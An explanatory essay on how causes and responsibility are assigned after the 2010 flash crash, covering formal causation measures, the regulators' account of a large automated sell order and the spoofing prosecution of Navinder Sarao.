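# Assigning causes after failures involving many interacting automated systems

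## The crash of May 6, 2010 and what it means to name a cause

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Computer programs belonging to many separate firms do much of the buying and selling in US stock markets, and each program reacts to what the others have just done. Regulators, prosecutors and academics have since studied the trading records, and they still explain the crash in different ways. Similar disputes arise when many automated systems interact and something goes wrong, and they have begun to arise over groups of AI agents. The 2010 crash is the best-studied case, so it is a good example for understanding what these disputes are about.

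The price path is not in dispute. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, described it to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later (Schapiro, 2010, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*). According to that testimony, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down 161 points at 2:00 p.m. New York time, on a day of worry about Greek debt. By 2:42 it stood at 10,445.84, about 3.9% below the previous day's close. It then lost another 573 points in five minutes and touched 9,872.57 at 2:47, just under 1,000 points down on the day. It regained 543 points in the next minute and a half and closed down 348 points, or 3.2%, which was an ordinary loss for a bad day.

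Some individual shares had much stranger price moves. Procter & Gamble fell about 36% at its worst. One stock opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again. These were exceptions, since more than 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But in *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' final count of over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

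A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. It settles in cash, and in May 2010 one contract was worth a little over $50,000. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform, which keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody meets that price. A market order takes the best price on offer. When few buy offers are waiting, which traders call a thin book or poor liquidity, a market order to sell can go through at a price far below the previous one.

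Some shares traded at a penny because, once the serious offers had gone, only "stub quotes" remained. These were absurdly low or high offers that market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had posted to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Nobody expected to trade on them. High-frequency traders, also discussed below, are firms whose programs trade very often and hold positions only briefly.

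The explanations diverge from here. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, gave most weight to one very large automated sell order, placed when traders were already nervous. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before they trade. Academic studies have variously pointed to competition for speed among high-frequency traders, a broken price link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index, and abnormal order flow hours beforehand. Lincoln Daily News reported that the exchange thought the large sale probably did not trigger the plunge and blamed widespread concern about the news. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

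### Three questions that are easy to run together

Some of this apparent disagreement comes from mixing different questions. In *HANSARD*, a proposal for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what happened (reconstruction), what brought it about (causal attribution) and who must answer for it (accountability). They argue that each question needs its own kind of evidence and that current practice conflates them.

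The reconstruction of May 6 was slow but mostly succeeded. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser, described the work in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. The CFTC assembled the E-mini data in a few weeks because all of it came from a single exchange. A dedicated team needed three months for the data on shares, which trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases. People who knew the data warned that nobody could rebuild the day to the millisecond, so the investigators mostly worked in one-minute steps. That was enough to put the main events in order. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini book fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and about 1,000 shortly before 2:45. The shortage of buyers in individual shares came after the one in the E-mini.

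Schapiro warned the senators against inferring from the order of events that the trouble in futures caused the trouble in shares. Professional traders trade on the gap between futures and share prices, so share prices follow futures prices on any day. Futures would therefore be expected to move first whatever the trigger was, though the trouble in futures may still have caused the trouble in shares.

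Either causation or accountability can exist without the other. Some firms that had been active all day stopped buying as prices fell, which very likely made the fall worse. Schapiro nonetheless allowed that they may have acted properly under the rules, since a firm could reasonably have concluded from its risk model that the market was too dangerous. Conversely, a court can convict a trader of spoofing without deciding what the orders did to the market, because the offence depends on what the trader intended.

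### The but-for test, and two ways it breaks

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. To apply the test, one imagines the world without the act but otherwise unchanged, and asks whether the harm would still have happened. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), a computer scientist's survey of the subject, traces the idea back at least to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

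In a hypothetical market much simpler than the real one, three programs, A, B and C, each sell 40 contracts in the same minute. The market breaks once sales reach 80, so their combined sales of 120 break it. Without A, the other two would still have sold 80, and the market would still have broken. The same is true if B or C is removed instead. None of the three is therefore a but-for cause, and if we used only the but-for test, we would conclude that none of them caused the crash, even though it resulted entirely from their selling.

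This is overdetermination, where more causes were at work than the outcome needed, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. Halpern uses the example of a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist's match at the same time, when either alone would have burned the forest. It seems wrong to excuse the arsonist because the lightning would have burned it anyway.

Preemption is a subtler failure of the but-for test, and it depends on timing. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause. But everyone agrees that she, not Billy, broke the bottle. The same thing happens in a market if A and B sell first, the price breaks on B's last contract, and C's order arrives a moment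 later. A and B did the damage, yet the but-for test identifies neither as a cause, because C would have replaced whichever one held back.

### Actual causation

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a repair. Describe the situation with variables and with equations for how each variable depends on the others. In the three-seller case the variables are how much each program sells (0 or 40) and whether the market breaks, and there is one equation: it breaks if the total is 80 or more. An event X is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, which Halpern labels AC1 to AC3:

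- X and the outcome both really happened.
- The variables divide into those on the path from X to the outcome and those off to the side, and there is some setting of the side variables under which two things hold. Changing X removes the outcome. And with X left as it was, the outcome still occurs, even when only some of the side variables take their new values and any of the variables on the path go back to the values they really had.
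- X contains nothing superfluous, so that "A sold and somebody sneezed" does not count.

The result depends almost entirely on the second condition. To test A, suppose that B had not sold. A and C would then sell 80 together, and the market would break. If A had not sold either, C would sell only 40, and the market would hold. A is therefore an actual cause, and the same reasoning applies to B and C. This agrees with what most people would have said at the start.

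The clause about putting path variables back to their real values handles preemption. The model needs an added variable for whether C's order reached an unbroken market, which it did not in the late-arrival story. C can be made to look like a cause only by supposing that A never sold. But if the added variable keeps its real value under that supposition, nothing breaks the market, so C fails the test, while A and B pass it.

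This works only if the model contains that extra variable. If it contains only the three totals, C counts as a cause just like the others. Halpern concludes that arguing that one candidate preempted another requires some recorded fact that would have differed had the other been the real cause, such as the side on which a bullet entered. In a market, the obvious choice is a time stamp. The E-mini records that Kirilenko and colleagues used give times to the nearest second and a sequence number that orders the trades within each second, so one can tell which sale came first. The investigators' minute-by-minute picture of the share market could not show which of two orders in the same minute came first.

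The definition has also changed over time, which affects the result for the three sellers. Sardianos and colleagues adopt a version that Halpern published in 2015, under which the side variables may be held only at their actual values. This rules out supposing that B did not sell. A alone is then no longer a cause, because B and C actually sold 80 contracts between them. Any two sellers together do count as a cause, because removing both leaves only 40 contracts. So whether seller A "caused the crash" or was "part of a cause of the crash" depends on which version of the definition one uses, and the difference would matter to a defendant's lawyer.

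### Grading causes

Actual causation is all or nothing, which is unsatisfying when there are many causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility instead. The degree is 0 if X is not a cause. If X is a cause, the degree is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on X alone. In an election won 6–5, the result depends on each of the six winning votes, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. In an 11–0 win, five others must switch before any one vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6. For our sellers, one other program has to drop out before A becomes decisive, so k is 1, and A, B and C each have degree 1/2.

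These degrees are not shares. Three halves make one and a half, and the six voters in the close election add up to six. Anyone who wants the parts to add up to the whole, as a court dividing damages might, needs another measure, and Sardianos and colleagues use the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Line the sellers up in every possible order and add them one at a time. In each order, note whose arrival breaks the market. A seller's Shapley share is the fraction of orders in which that seller tips it. Three sellers can line up in six ways, the second in line always tips the market, and each seller is second in two of the six. Each share is 1/3. (Sardianos and colleagues count by removing agents until the harm disappears, where this account adds them until it appears. The shares come out the same.)

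The three measures react differently when the numbers change.

| Sales and breaking point | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40; breaks at 80 | none | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| 40, 40, 40; breaks at 81 | all three | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| 40, 40, 40; breaks at 40 | none | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| 60, 40, 20; breaks at 80 | the seller of 60 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
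| 80, 20, 20; breaks at 80 | the seller of 80 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| ten sellers of 40; breaks at 80 | none | 1/9 each | 1/10 each |

In the second row, the breaking point rises by one contract, from 80 to 81, and two sellers are no longer enough. All three sales are now necessary, so every seller goes from not being a but-for cause to being one, with full responsibility, even though nobody behaved differently. We can stipulate the breaking point in an invented market, but in a real one we have to estimate it with a model of how other traders would have reacted, and any such model could easily be off by one part in eighty. The Shapley share is steadier because it carries less information. It is 1/3 in each of the first three rows, whether every seller was necessary or any one of them would have been enough.

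In the fourth row, the sellers of 40 and 20 get identical scores on every measure, although one sold twice as much. This is because the measures depend only on which combinations of sellers were enough to break the market, and either of these two was enough together with the seller of 60. Many people would want the larger seller to bear more responsibility. The Shapley shares in the table also depend only on totals, so they would still give 1/3 to C in the story where C arrived too late to have any effect.

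Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says that the degree of responsibility matches how people assign responsibility at a qualitative level. But Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Saxena and colleagues in which no formal measure agreed consistently with human judgments. For that reason, they want investigators to report the measures and leave the verdict to someone else. That seems right, because the measures are useful for saying precisely how two cases differ but much less useful for deciding how much blame each party deserves.

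### Triggers, conditions and buyers who were not there

So far we have treated the breaking point as given. Suppose this invented market could normally absorb 200 contracts in a minute, but on this day it broke at 80. Was the cause the selling or the thin order book? In ordinary speech, the sale is the trigger, the event that starts the failure, and the thin book is a condition, a standing state that lets the trigger have its effect. Halpern notes that lawyers also draw this distinction (lightning causes the forest fire, while oxygen is a condition) and that nobody seems to have formalised it carefully. He offers two ways to do so. The first puts conditions in the background that the model takes as given, so they cannot count as causes. The second defines a condition as a state much more normal than its alternatives, whereas a cause is usually a bit out of the ordinary.

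The two approaches give different answers for May 6. A model of a single sale takes the state of the order book as given. The second approach treats the thin book as a candidate cause, because buy offers in the E-mini had fallen by more than half before the plunge began, which was abnormal. Much of the difference between "a large order did it" and "no one culprit" depends on whether the state of the book is taken as given.

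Considering what is normal also helps decide which omissions to count as causes. Berman remarked that when Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23%, buyers across the whole market could not come up with about $25 million to buy them, and the shares kept falling. Suppose that this sum would have stopped the fall, and that any of a hundred firms could have spent it. Then the but-for test, which identified none of the three sellers as a cause, counts every firm's staying away as a cause of what followed.

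Halpern discusses the same puzzle with a hospital of 100 doctors, none of whom treats a sick patient. He answers that only one doctor was assigned to the patient, so only that doctor's inaction departs from the norm. Share dealers' duties also differed. Some had a formal obligation to keep buying, as Schapiro told the Senate, and others, including some high-frequency traders, had none. But nobody in the E-mini had such an obligation, as Kirilenko and colleagues point out. So no absent E-mini buyer was a cause if the norm is legal duty, but quite a few may have been if the norm is what these firms did on every other day.

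Halpern concedes that a modeller who is free to choose what counts as normal can make any causal claim come out false. More generally, two people can accept the same definition, build slightly different models and get opposite answers. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks people should then argue about which model describes the world better rather than about what "cause" means. That is some help to a court hearing two expert witnesses, though, as he says, his framework does not decide between their models.

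The framework fits markets poorly in two further ways. First, it assumes that influence runs in one direction, but in a market falling prices cause selling, which lowers prices further. An investigator can remove this loop by giving each minute's price its own variable, but the model then becomes much larger, with many more equations to defend. Second, when one event causes another and that event causes a third, the first does not always count as a cause of the third. In another of Halpern's hospital stories, one dose of a drug cures a patient and two doses kill. Monday's doctor gives a dose, which causes Tuesday's doctor not to give a second one, and that omission keeps the patient alive. Yet Monday's dose did not cause the patient to be alive on Wednesday, since without it the patient would only have been sick for a day longer. So an investigator who shows that a sale caused the fall in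 futures, and that the fall in futures caused the fall in shares, has still not quite shown that the sale caused the fall in shares.

### What the seller could have known

Courts also consider whether harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the actor's place could have expected harm of that kind. Someone who sets off an unforeseeable disaster will often escape liability. The closest formal measure is Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which is the average responsibility the actor would bear across the situations the actor thought possible. They note that courts may care less about what a person knew than about what the person should have known, and the same calculation works using the situations the person should have thought possible.

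Suppose seller A's operator could reasonably have put the chance of one other program selling 40 in the same minute at one in ten, and the chance of two others doing so at almost zero. With one other seller, A's sale would be decisive and A's responsibility would be 1. With none, the market would hold. A's expected responsibility is therefore 1/10, although its actual responsibility is 1/2 because both others did sell. If the operator should have known that both were selling, blame rises to 1/2 as well. Blame thus depends heavily on how much of the order book, and of other people's intentions, a careful operator could have seen.

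Neither number reflects intention. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left it out, along with the question of what else the actor might have done, and they say that moral judgments need both. The law does consider intention. When Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob ignites it with a cigarette, the law treats her spill as a cause of the fire if he dropped the cigarette carelessly, but not if he threw it in maliciously. Halpern shows how a model that includes norms can reproduce this distinction. If one of the three sellers were a spoofer, the other two might have a similar defence.

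### How attribution fails

An investigation can apply these tests and still fail to identify a cause. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government on AI agents that work together, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways this happens. Each has a counterpart in the market.

The record may be incomplete, which can make an overdetermined failure look as if it had but-for causes. If nobody logged C's sales, the investigator sees only A and B selling 80 between them and wrongly concludes that each was a but-for cause.

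Even when the record is complete, the decisive step may be hard to find. The E-mini data come close to this case. They cover every account and every trade in sequence at one venue, yet people have argued for years over what they mean. Reid and colleagues classify both this problem and that of an incomplete record under better record-keeping. That is plainly right for an incomplete record but doubtful for a complete one, unless "record" includes what would have happened otherwise, which no log of actual trades contains. Learning that would require running the episode again with a step changed, or modeling it.

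The last possibility is that there is no decisive step. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm. The SEC's interviews about May 6 contain many examples. Firms told Berman's teams that they had pulled back because they were hitting their own limits on positions and losses, and because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. They could not trade on faulty prices and did not much want to trade on real ones. Each of those decisions is hard to call a mistake, but together they removed the buyers. Reid and colleagues conclude that harm of this kind can be attributed only to the participants as a set. The formulas still produce a figure for each member. With 1,000 equal sellers, where 500 would have been enough to cause the harm, each seller's degree of responsibility is 1/501.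 That figure is correct, but it does not identify anything that any one seller should have done differently.

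## The regulators' explanation: one large sell order in a nervous market

The SEC and CFTC staff eventually singled out one seller, but took almost five months to decide how much that seller mattered. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out on May 18, twelve days after the crash, and contained six working hypotheses but no explanation. The staff suspected that selling in index products had spread to individual shares, that electronic market makers had withdrawn, and that conflicting rules at different exchanges had made the shortage of buyers worse. They also wanted to examine stub quotes, stop-loss orders (which become sell orders once the price falls to a set level), and exchange-traded funds, or ETFs, which usually track an index and have shares that trade like a company's. They had found no sign of a typing error, hacking or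 terrorism, but could not completely rule these out.

This first report already describes the seller, without naming it. About 250 firms had handled E-mini trades between 2:00 and 3:00, and the CFTC staff looked most closely at the twenty accounts with the largest positions. Nearly all had both bought and sold, but one had only sold, from about 2:32 to 2:51, and its sales made up around 9% of trading in that time. The law generally barred the staff from identifying the seller, but FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* recounts that Reuters had already named it as Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund manager in Kansas.

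The staff did not yet blame this sale for the crash. They noted that the same trader and others had made hedges of similar size before, and that the trader kept selling as prices recovered. Berman later explained that it would have been premature to give the trade a leading role based on price and volume patterns alone, because the trader had sold half of the contracts after 2:45, when the E-mini was already rising.

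### The September account

The final report, dated September 30, did give the trade a leading role. It begins by describing the market at 2:30, when the Dow was down about 2.5% and the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect, was up 22.5%. According to FOW, the buy orders in the E-mini book had shrunk to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon.

At 2:32 the fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. A fund that owns shares can sell index futures and gain on the futures if its shares fall. Kirilenko and colleagues quote the staff's description of the program, which aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". So it had no minimum price and no schedule, and would keep going until it had sold all 75,000.

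The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. In the previous twelve months there had been only two sales as large, one of them by the same manager. That earlier sale, which combined manual trading with a program, took five hours, while this one took about twenty minutes.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell in another when prices differ. The high-frequency traders together accumulated about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they then sold about 2,000 of them aggressively, meaning they accepted whatever buy offers were available. The program was selling at the same time, and the E-mini fell about 3% in those minutes.

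### How trading volume fed the selling

The staff's account depends on the fact that the 9% rule counted all trading, including contracts that high-frequency traders passed back and forth. If 100,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program's target for the next is to sell 9,000. If high-frequency traders double the total to 200,000 by trading the same contracts among themselves, the target rises to 18,000, even though no additional investor wants to keep any. High volume usually means that the market can easily absorb a large order, but here some of the volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

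The loop has limits. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands five times in all, adding five contracts to the volume. The program then sells 9% of that, or 0.45 contracts, a minute later. Those sales lead to others in turn, and the series 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … adds up to about 1.8. The program would therefore sell at nearly twice the rate it would have reached if its own sales had added nothing to the volume. For each sale to lead to more than one further sale, the contracts would have to change hands at least twelve times. The total was fixed at 75,000, so the loop could only affect how fast the contracts reached the market.

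According to the report, in the last seconds of the fall, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect. During those 14 seconds the price fell another 1.7%, and the buy orders left in the book were worth about $58 million.

These figures show that heavy trading can continue with almost no lasting buyers, but they are weak evidence for the feedback loop. At 9% of volume, 27,000 contracts would raise the program's sales over the next minute by about 2,400. Trading stopped at 2:45:28, one second after the burst ended, so nearly all of that extra selling would have come after the low. Even a program that recalculated continuously would have sold only a few hundred more contracts before the halt. If the loop helped push prices down, it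 must have done so mostly through the volume of the preceding minutes, when high-frequency traders were already trading heavily.

### From futures to funds and shares

Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market by buying E-minis, which had become cheap, and selling either the shares in the S&P 500 or SPY, the largest ETF that tracks it. Within four and a half minutes, the E-mini had fallen about 5% and SPY about 6%. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting for SPY had dropped to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of the morning's level.

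The staff treated what happened next in individual shares and other ETFs as a separate crisis, which got worse while the E-mini was recovering. Many firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too fast, and people had to decide whether to switch them back on. They described worries about risk limits and bad data to Berman's teams. Some also feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and others feared that the exchanges would cancel some trades afterwards and leave them holding one half of a paired position. Some went back to trading by hand, which they could do for only a few securities. Meanwhile, dealers that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent many of those orders to the exchanges, where the orders competed for the few buyers left. Stop-loss orders added to the selling. ETFs were affected most, and made up about 70% of the securities whose trades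 the exchanges later cancelled.

High-frequency traders sold here too. Berman reported that 17 such firms did between 40% and 50% of share trading by value that day, roughly their usual proportion, and that their programs shifted towards aggressive selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45. He concluded that they had joined the wave of selling as prices fell but had not directly caused it.

The interviews also contradicted one of the hypotheses from May. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too far, while other exchanges had not, and two exchanges had stopped routing orders to a third that was responding slowly. The staff expected to hear a lot about both, but the firms that had withdrawn said that neither had stopped them from trading, because they sent their orders directly to each exchange. This is decent evidence, since it comes from the firms whose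 absence mattered and went against what the staff expected. The interviews are weaker evidence of why those firms left, because prudence is also the most respectable reason they could have given.

### Five seconds without trading

The E-mini stopped falling when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds. Stop Logic is a safeguard against chains of stop-loss orders, in which each sale lowers the price enough to set off the next. It pauses trading when such a chain would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or roughly 0.6%. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then set a new price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and the E-mini began to climb, followed by SPY.

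The staff took this to show that a pause gives people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, went further in a statement on October 1, saying that the pause had ultimately led to the rally. The mechanism makes sense, particularly for a market short of buyers who need a moment to decide. But the direct evidence is one recovery right after one halt. The safeguard acts only after an extreme move, and some extreme moves would reverse without it. It had also gone off several times in the preceding few years, including in autumn 2008, and comparing this halt with those would be a better test.

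The program kept selling after the halt. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt, or some 2,700 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, at more than twice that rate, yet prices rose. Any effect the order had while prices were falling therefore depended heavily on how few buyers there were.

### Where the account becomes causal

Most of the staff's report reconstructs what happened, including the times, the quantities and the state of the E-mini order book. It also makes three causal claims: the program's selling drained the order book of buy orders, the fall in futures then set off the withdrawal from shares, and the halt ended the plunge in the E-mini.

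Berman said that the program's individual sales did not coincide with all of the moves in the E-mini's price, and that the investigation would have been a lot easier if they had. The CFTC instead studied the order's effect on other traders, second by second, and found that it "dynamically changed the behavior of other market participants" after a delay of a few minutes. An effect that takes several minutes and passes through other traders' programs is hard to separate from whatever else happened in the meantime.

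Berman described two kinds of evidence, market data and interviews, and mentioned no inspection of the trading programs. The staff could see what each E-mini account did but not what its program would have done if the large order had been absent, smaller or slower, which is the information the but-for test requires.

The published totals allow a rough test of whether the program was a but-for cause. Between 2:32 and 2:45, "fundamental" sellers, who wanted a lasting change in their positions, sold about 80,000 contracts net. Fundamental buyers took about 50,000, which left 30,000 for intermediaries and arbitrageurs. Without the program's 35,000, the other fundamental sellers would have sold 45,000, slightly fewer than the buyers took. The program therefore looks like a but-for cause, but only if everyone else would have behaved the same way without it, and they surely wouldn't have. Some of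 the buyers came because prices had dropped, and some of the other sellers may have sold for the same reason. Fundamental selling ran at 13 times its level in the same minutes of the three previous days, and would still have been about seven times that level without the program, which shows how nervous the market was.

The academic paper closest to the report does not provide an independent check either. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the staff based their E-mini narrative partly on the paper's first version. Kirilenko was working at the CFTC at the time, and he presented the report's findings to the agencies' advisers that November.

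### Trigger or sole cause

Press coverage made the claim sound simpler than it was. FOW's headline was that the trade "caused" the crash, but its article called the trade the main trigger. The staff's more general lesson was that in a stressed market, automated execution of a large order can trigger extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores price. Kirilenko's summary in the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Minutes of November 5, 2010 Meeting* (2010) covers general uncertainty, the large sell program, and the spread of volatility to other markets. In a lecture the following March, *The Flash Crash of 2010*, Berman (2011) pointed to a confluence of events. Schapiro and Gensler (2010), who chaired the two agencies, said in their joint statement only that the report "identifies what happened".

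In the staff's account, the order triggered the crash, and the thin, anxious market let it do damage. That account leaves open which aspect of the order was to blame. The crash might not have happened if the fund manager had sold nothing, if the program had refused to sell below some price, or if the sale had taken five hours. The staff's emphasis on price and speed suggests that they blamed the way the manager sold more than the decision to sell. Their closest comparison was the manager's earlier five-hour sale, but it differed from the May 6 sale in both speed and market conditions, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

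### The seller's defence and the exchange's objection

Waddell & Reed had defended its trade in May, before the final report. FOW quotes its statement that it was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini while prices fell, that its sales were about 1% of the day's volume, and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. The firm added that the E-mini had rallied during its trade, and that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened for less than a second.

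CME Group also defended the orders in October. It called them legitimate hedging, entered in small quantities that adapted to the market, and pointed out that nobody else knew the size of the whole order. It also gave percentages that look very different from those calculated from the staff's figures.

| What the sale is measured against | Size of the sale |
|---|---|
| All E-mini trading on May 6 | 1.3% |
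| E-mini trading while the program ran | under 9% |
| E-mini sales in the 3½ minutes before the low | under 5% |
| Net sales by all fundamental sellers, 2:32 to 2:45 | about 44% |
| Buy orders waiting in the book in early afternoon | about 155% |

The first three figures, from CME Group, use trading volume, which counts a contract again each time somebody resells it. This makes the order look small on a day of heavy reselling. The other two are better guides to whether there were enough buyers willing to hold the contracts, although the last one overstates the problem a little because new buyers can arrive while an order is being filled.

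CME Group's figure for the last 3½ minutes, the steepest part of the fall, is harder to dismiss. Other traders made more than 95% of the sales in that period. The 9% rule may account for some of this, because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new. But volume would have had to grow by at least 80% every minute for this lag alone to keep the share below 5%, which seems unlikely. The figure is compatible with the staff's view that the order had its effect through other traders, but it leaves their case resting almost entirely on those traders having sold because of the order, which is the part the staff were least able to test. The data firm Nanex also disputed the staff's description of how the program placed its orders, and a later study examined the seller's trades.

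CME Group has since moved further from the staff's account, saying in a statement on the Sarao case that it had concluded, "along with regulators", that the futures market did not cause the crash (CME Group, 2015). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the staff report, where the trigger is a sale of futures, unless "the futures market" means only the exchange's own systems.

The rally cited by the seller shows that its selling was not enough to push prices down once buyers had returned, but not that prices would have collapsed without it. Berman answered the seller's point about narrow price gaps. Orders within about a tenth of a percent of the current price stayed plentiful until well into the afternoon, which may be why the gap stayed narrow, but the book was emptying further from that price. Total buy orders were down to 15,000 contracts by 2:40.

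This answer supports the staff's explanation, but it also supports the argument that the seller could not have foreseen the effect of its order. The exchange showed traders only the ten price levels on either side of the last trade, so the fund manager could not have seen most of the shortage that the CFTC later found in the full order book. But the manager could see that the market was doing badly that day, and it had once taken five hours to complete a sale of this size.

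## The prosecution of Navinder Sarao for spoofing

In April 2015, British authorities arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport. The US Department of Justice had requested the arrest, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* (2015). The arrest made two sealed cases public. An FBI agent had sworn the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015) in February, and the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) had followed on April 17. Both accused Sarao of manipulating the E-mini market over several years, including on May 6, 2010, the day of the crash. In 2010, regulators had attributed the crash to a large sell program in an unsettled market and had not mentioned spoofing, so the new cases raised the question of whether they had missed a cause.

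### How the layering program worked

Sarao began commissioning software in January 2009, and his emails to programmers openly discussed spoofing. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) quotes one in which he wrote that when he was short (had sold contracts and would gain if the price fell), he wanted to "spoof it down". In others he complained of "getting hit on my spoofs", meaning that people were trading against orders he did not want filled. He asked for a "cancel if close" function to prevent this.

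The finished program placed four to six large sell orders at neighbouring prices, usually starting three or four ticks above the lowest asking price. A tick is the smallest step in the E-mini's price, 0.25 index points or $12.50 a contract. The orders sat within the ten price levels that other traders could see, but a buyer would have to use up all the cheaper offers before reaching them. When the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, typically within half a second. On twelve days that the CFTC examined, these orders averaged 504 contracts each, against seven for other traders' orders, and Sarao cancelled more than 99% of them unfilled.

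He made his money on other orders, which he wanted filled. With the program on, he repeatedly sold contracts and bought them back at slightly lower prices. When he switched it off and the price recovered, he repeatedly bought contracts and sold them at slightly higher prices. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) gives averages for the whole scheme. The program ran for about seven minutes at a time, the price fell by more than one tick (about 0.02%) while it ran, and Sarao's real trades were at least 1.7 times as profitable per contract as when he had no spoof orders in the book. By comparison, the E-mini fell by more than 200 ticks in the last few minutes of the crash.

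### What he did on May 6

Sarao used the program for more than four hours that day, mostly in one unusually long stretch. The table converts the Chicago times in the court papers to New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:20 a.m. | Sarao runs the program for about seven minutes with 2,100 contracts; the price falls 0.39% |
| 12:17 p.m. | He switches it on again with five orders of 600 contracts |
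| 1:33 | He starts adding separate sell orders of 188 or 289 contracts by hand |
| 2:13 | He adds a sixth layered order, for a total of 3,600 contracts |
| 2:32 | The fund manager's sell program starts |
| 2:40:12 | Sarao cancels all the layered orders |
| 2:41 | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45 | The period in which he placed the 188- and 289-contract orders ends |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts E-mini trading |

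During the long stretch, the layered orders made up between 20% and 29% of the sell side of the book. By the time Sarao cancelled them, they were nearly as large as the entire buy side. These comparisons use only the ten visible price levels, which is how the Department of Justice defined the order book. The regulators had counted about 15,000 contracts of buy orders at all prices at around 2:40, so the layered orders were equal to roughly a quarter of that total. Prosecutors also pointed out that Sarao modified orders for more than 20 million contracts that day, more than the rest of the market combined. That figure counts the same 600 contracts again each time the program moved them, so it reflects how often the orders were moved more than how large they were.

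The timing complicates the government's case. Prosecutors said that the price typically rebounded after Sarao switched the program off, but on May 6 it collapsed about a minute after he did so. The layered orders could therefore have contributed to the steepest fall only if their effect outlasted them, for instance if they had already discouraged buyers who did not come back.

Sarao's manual orders continued into the plunge, but they were much smaller. He placed 135 of them in 72 minutes and cancelled 132. He typically cancelled such orders within two seconds, and at that rate one would have been in the order book for at most about 6% of the time.

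He made $879,018 that day. Two days earlier, with no crash, he had made $876,823.

### What the government alleged about the crash

The CFTC alleged that Sarao's orders "contributed to an extreme order book imbalance", and that this imbalance contributed to conditions that caused the E-mini to fall 3.61% between 12:17 and 2:40, during the slow decline before the crash. To connect the imbalance to the crash itself, the CFTC cited the two agencies' preliminary findings of May 2010. These were working hypotheses, and they linked an excess of sell orders to the sudden loss of buyers. The Department of Justice made the same argument, describing the imbalance as "a cause, among other factors". Neither the CFTC nor the Department of Justice claimed that the crash would not have happened without Sarao.

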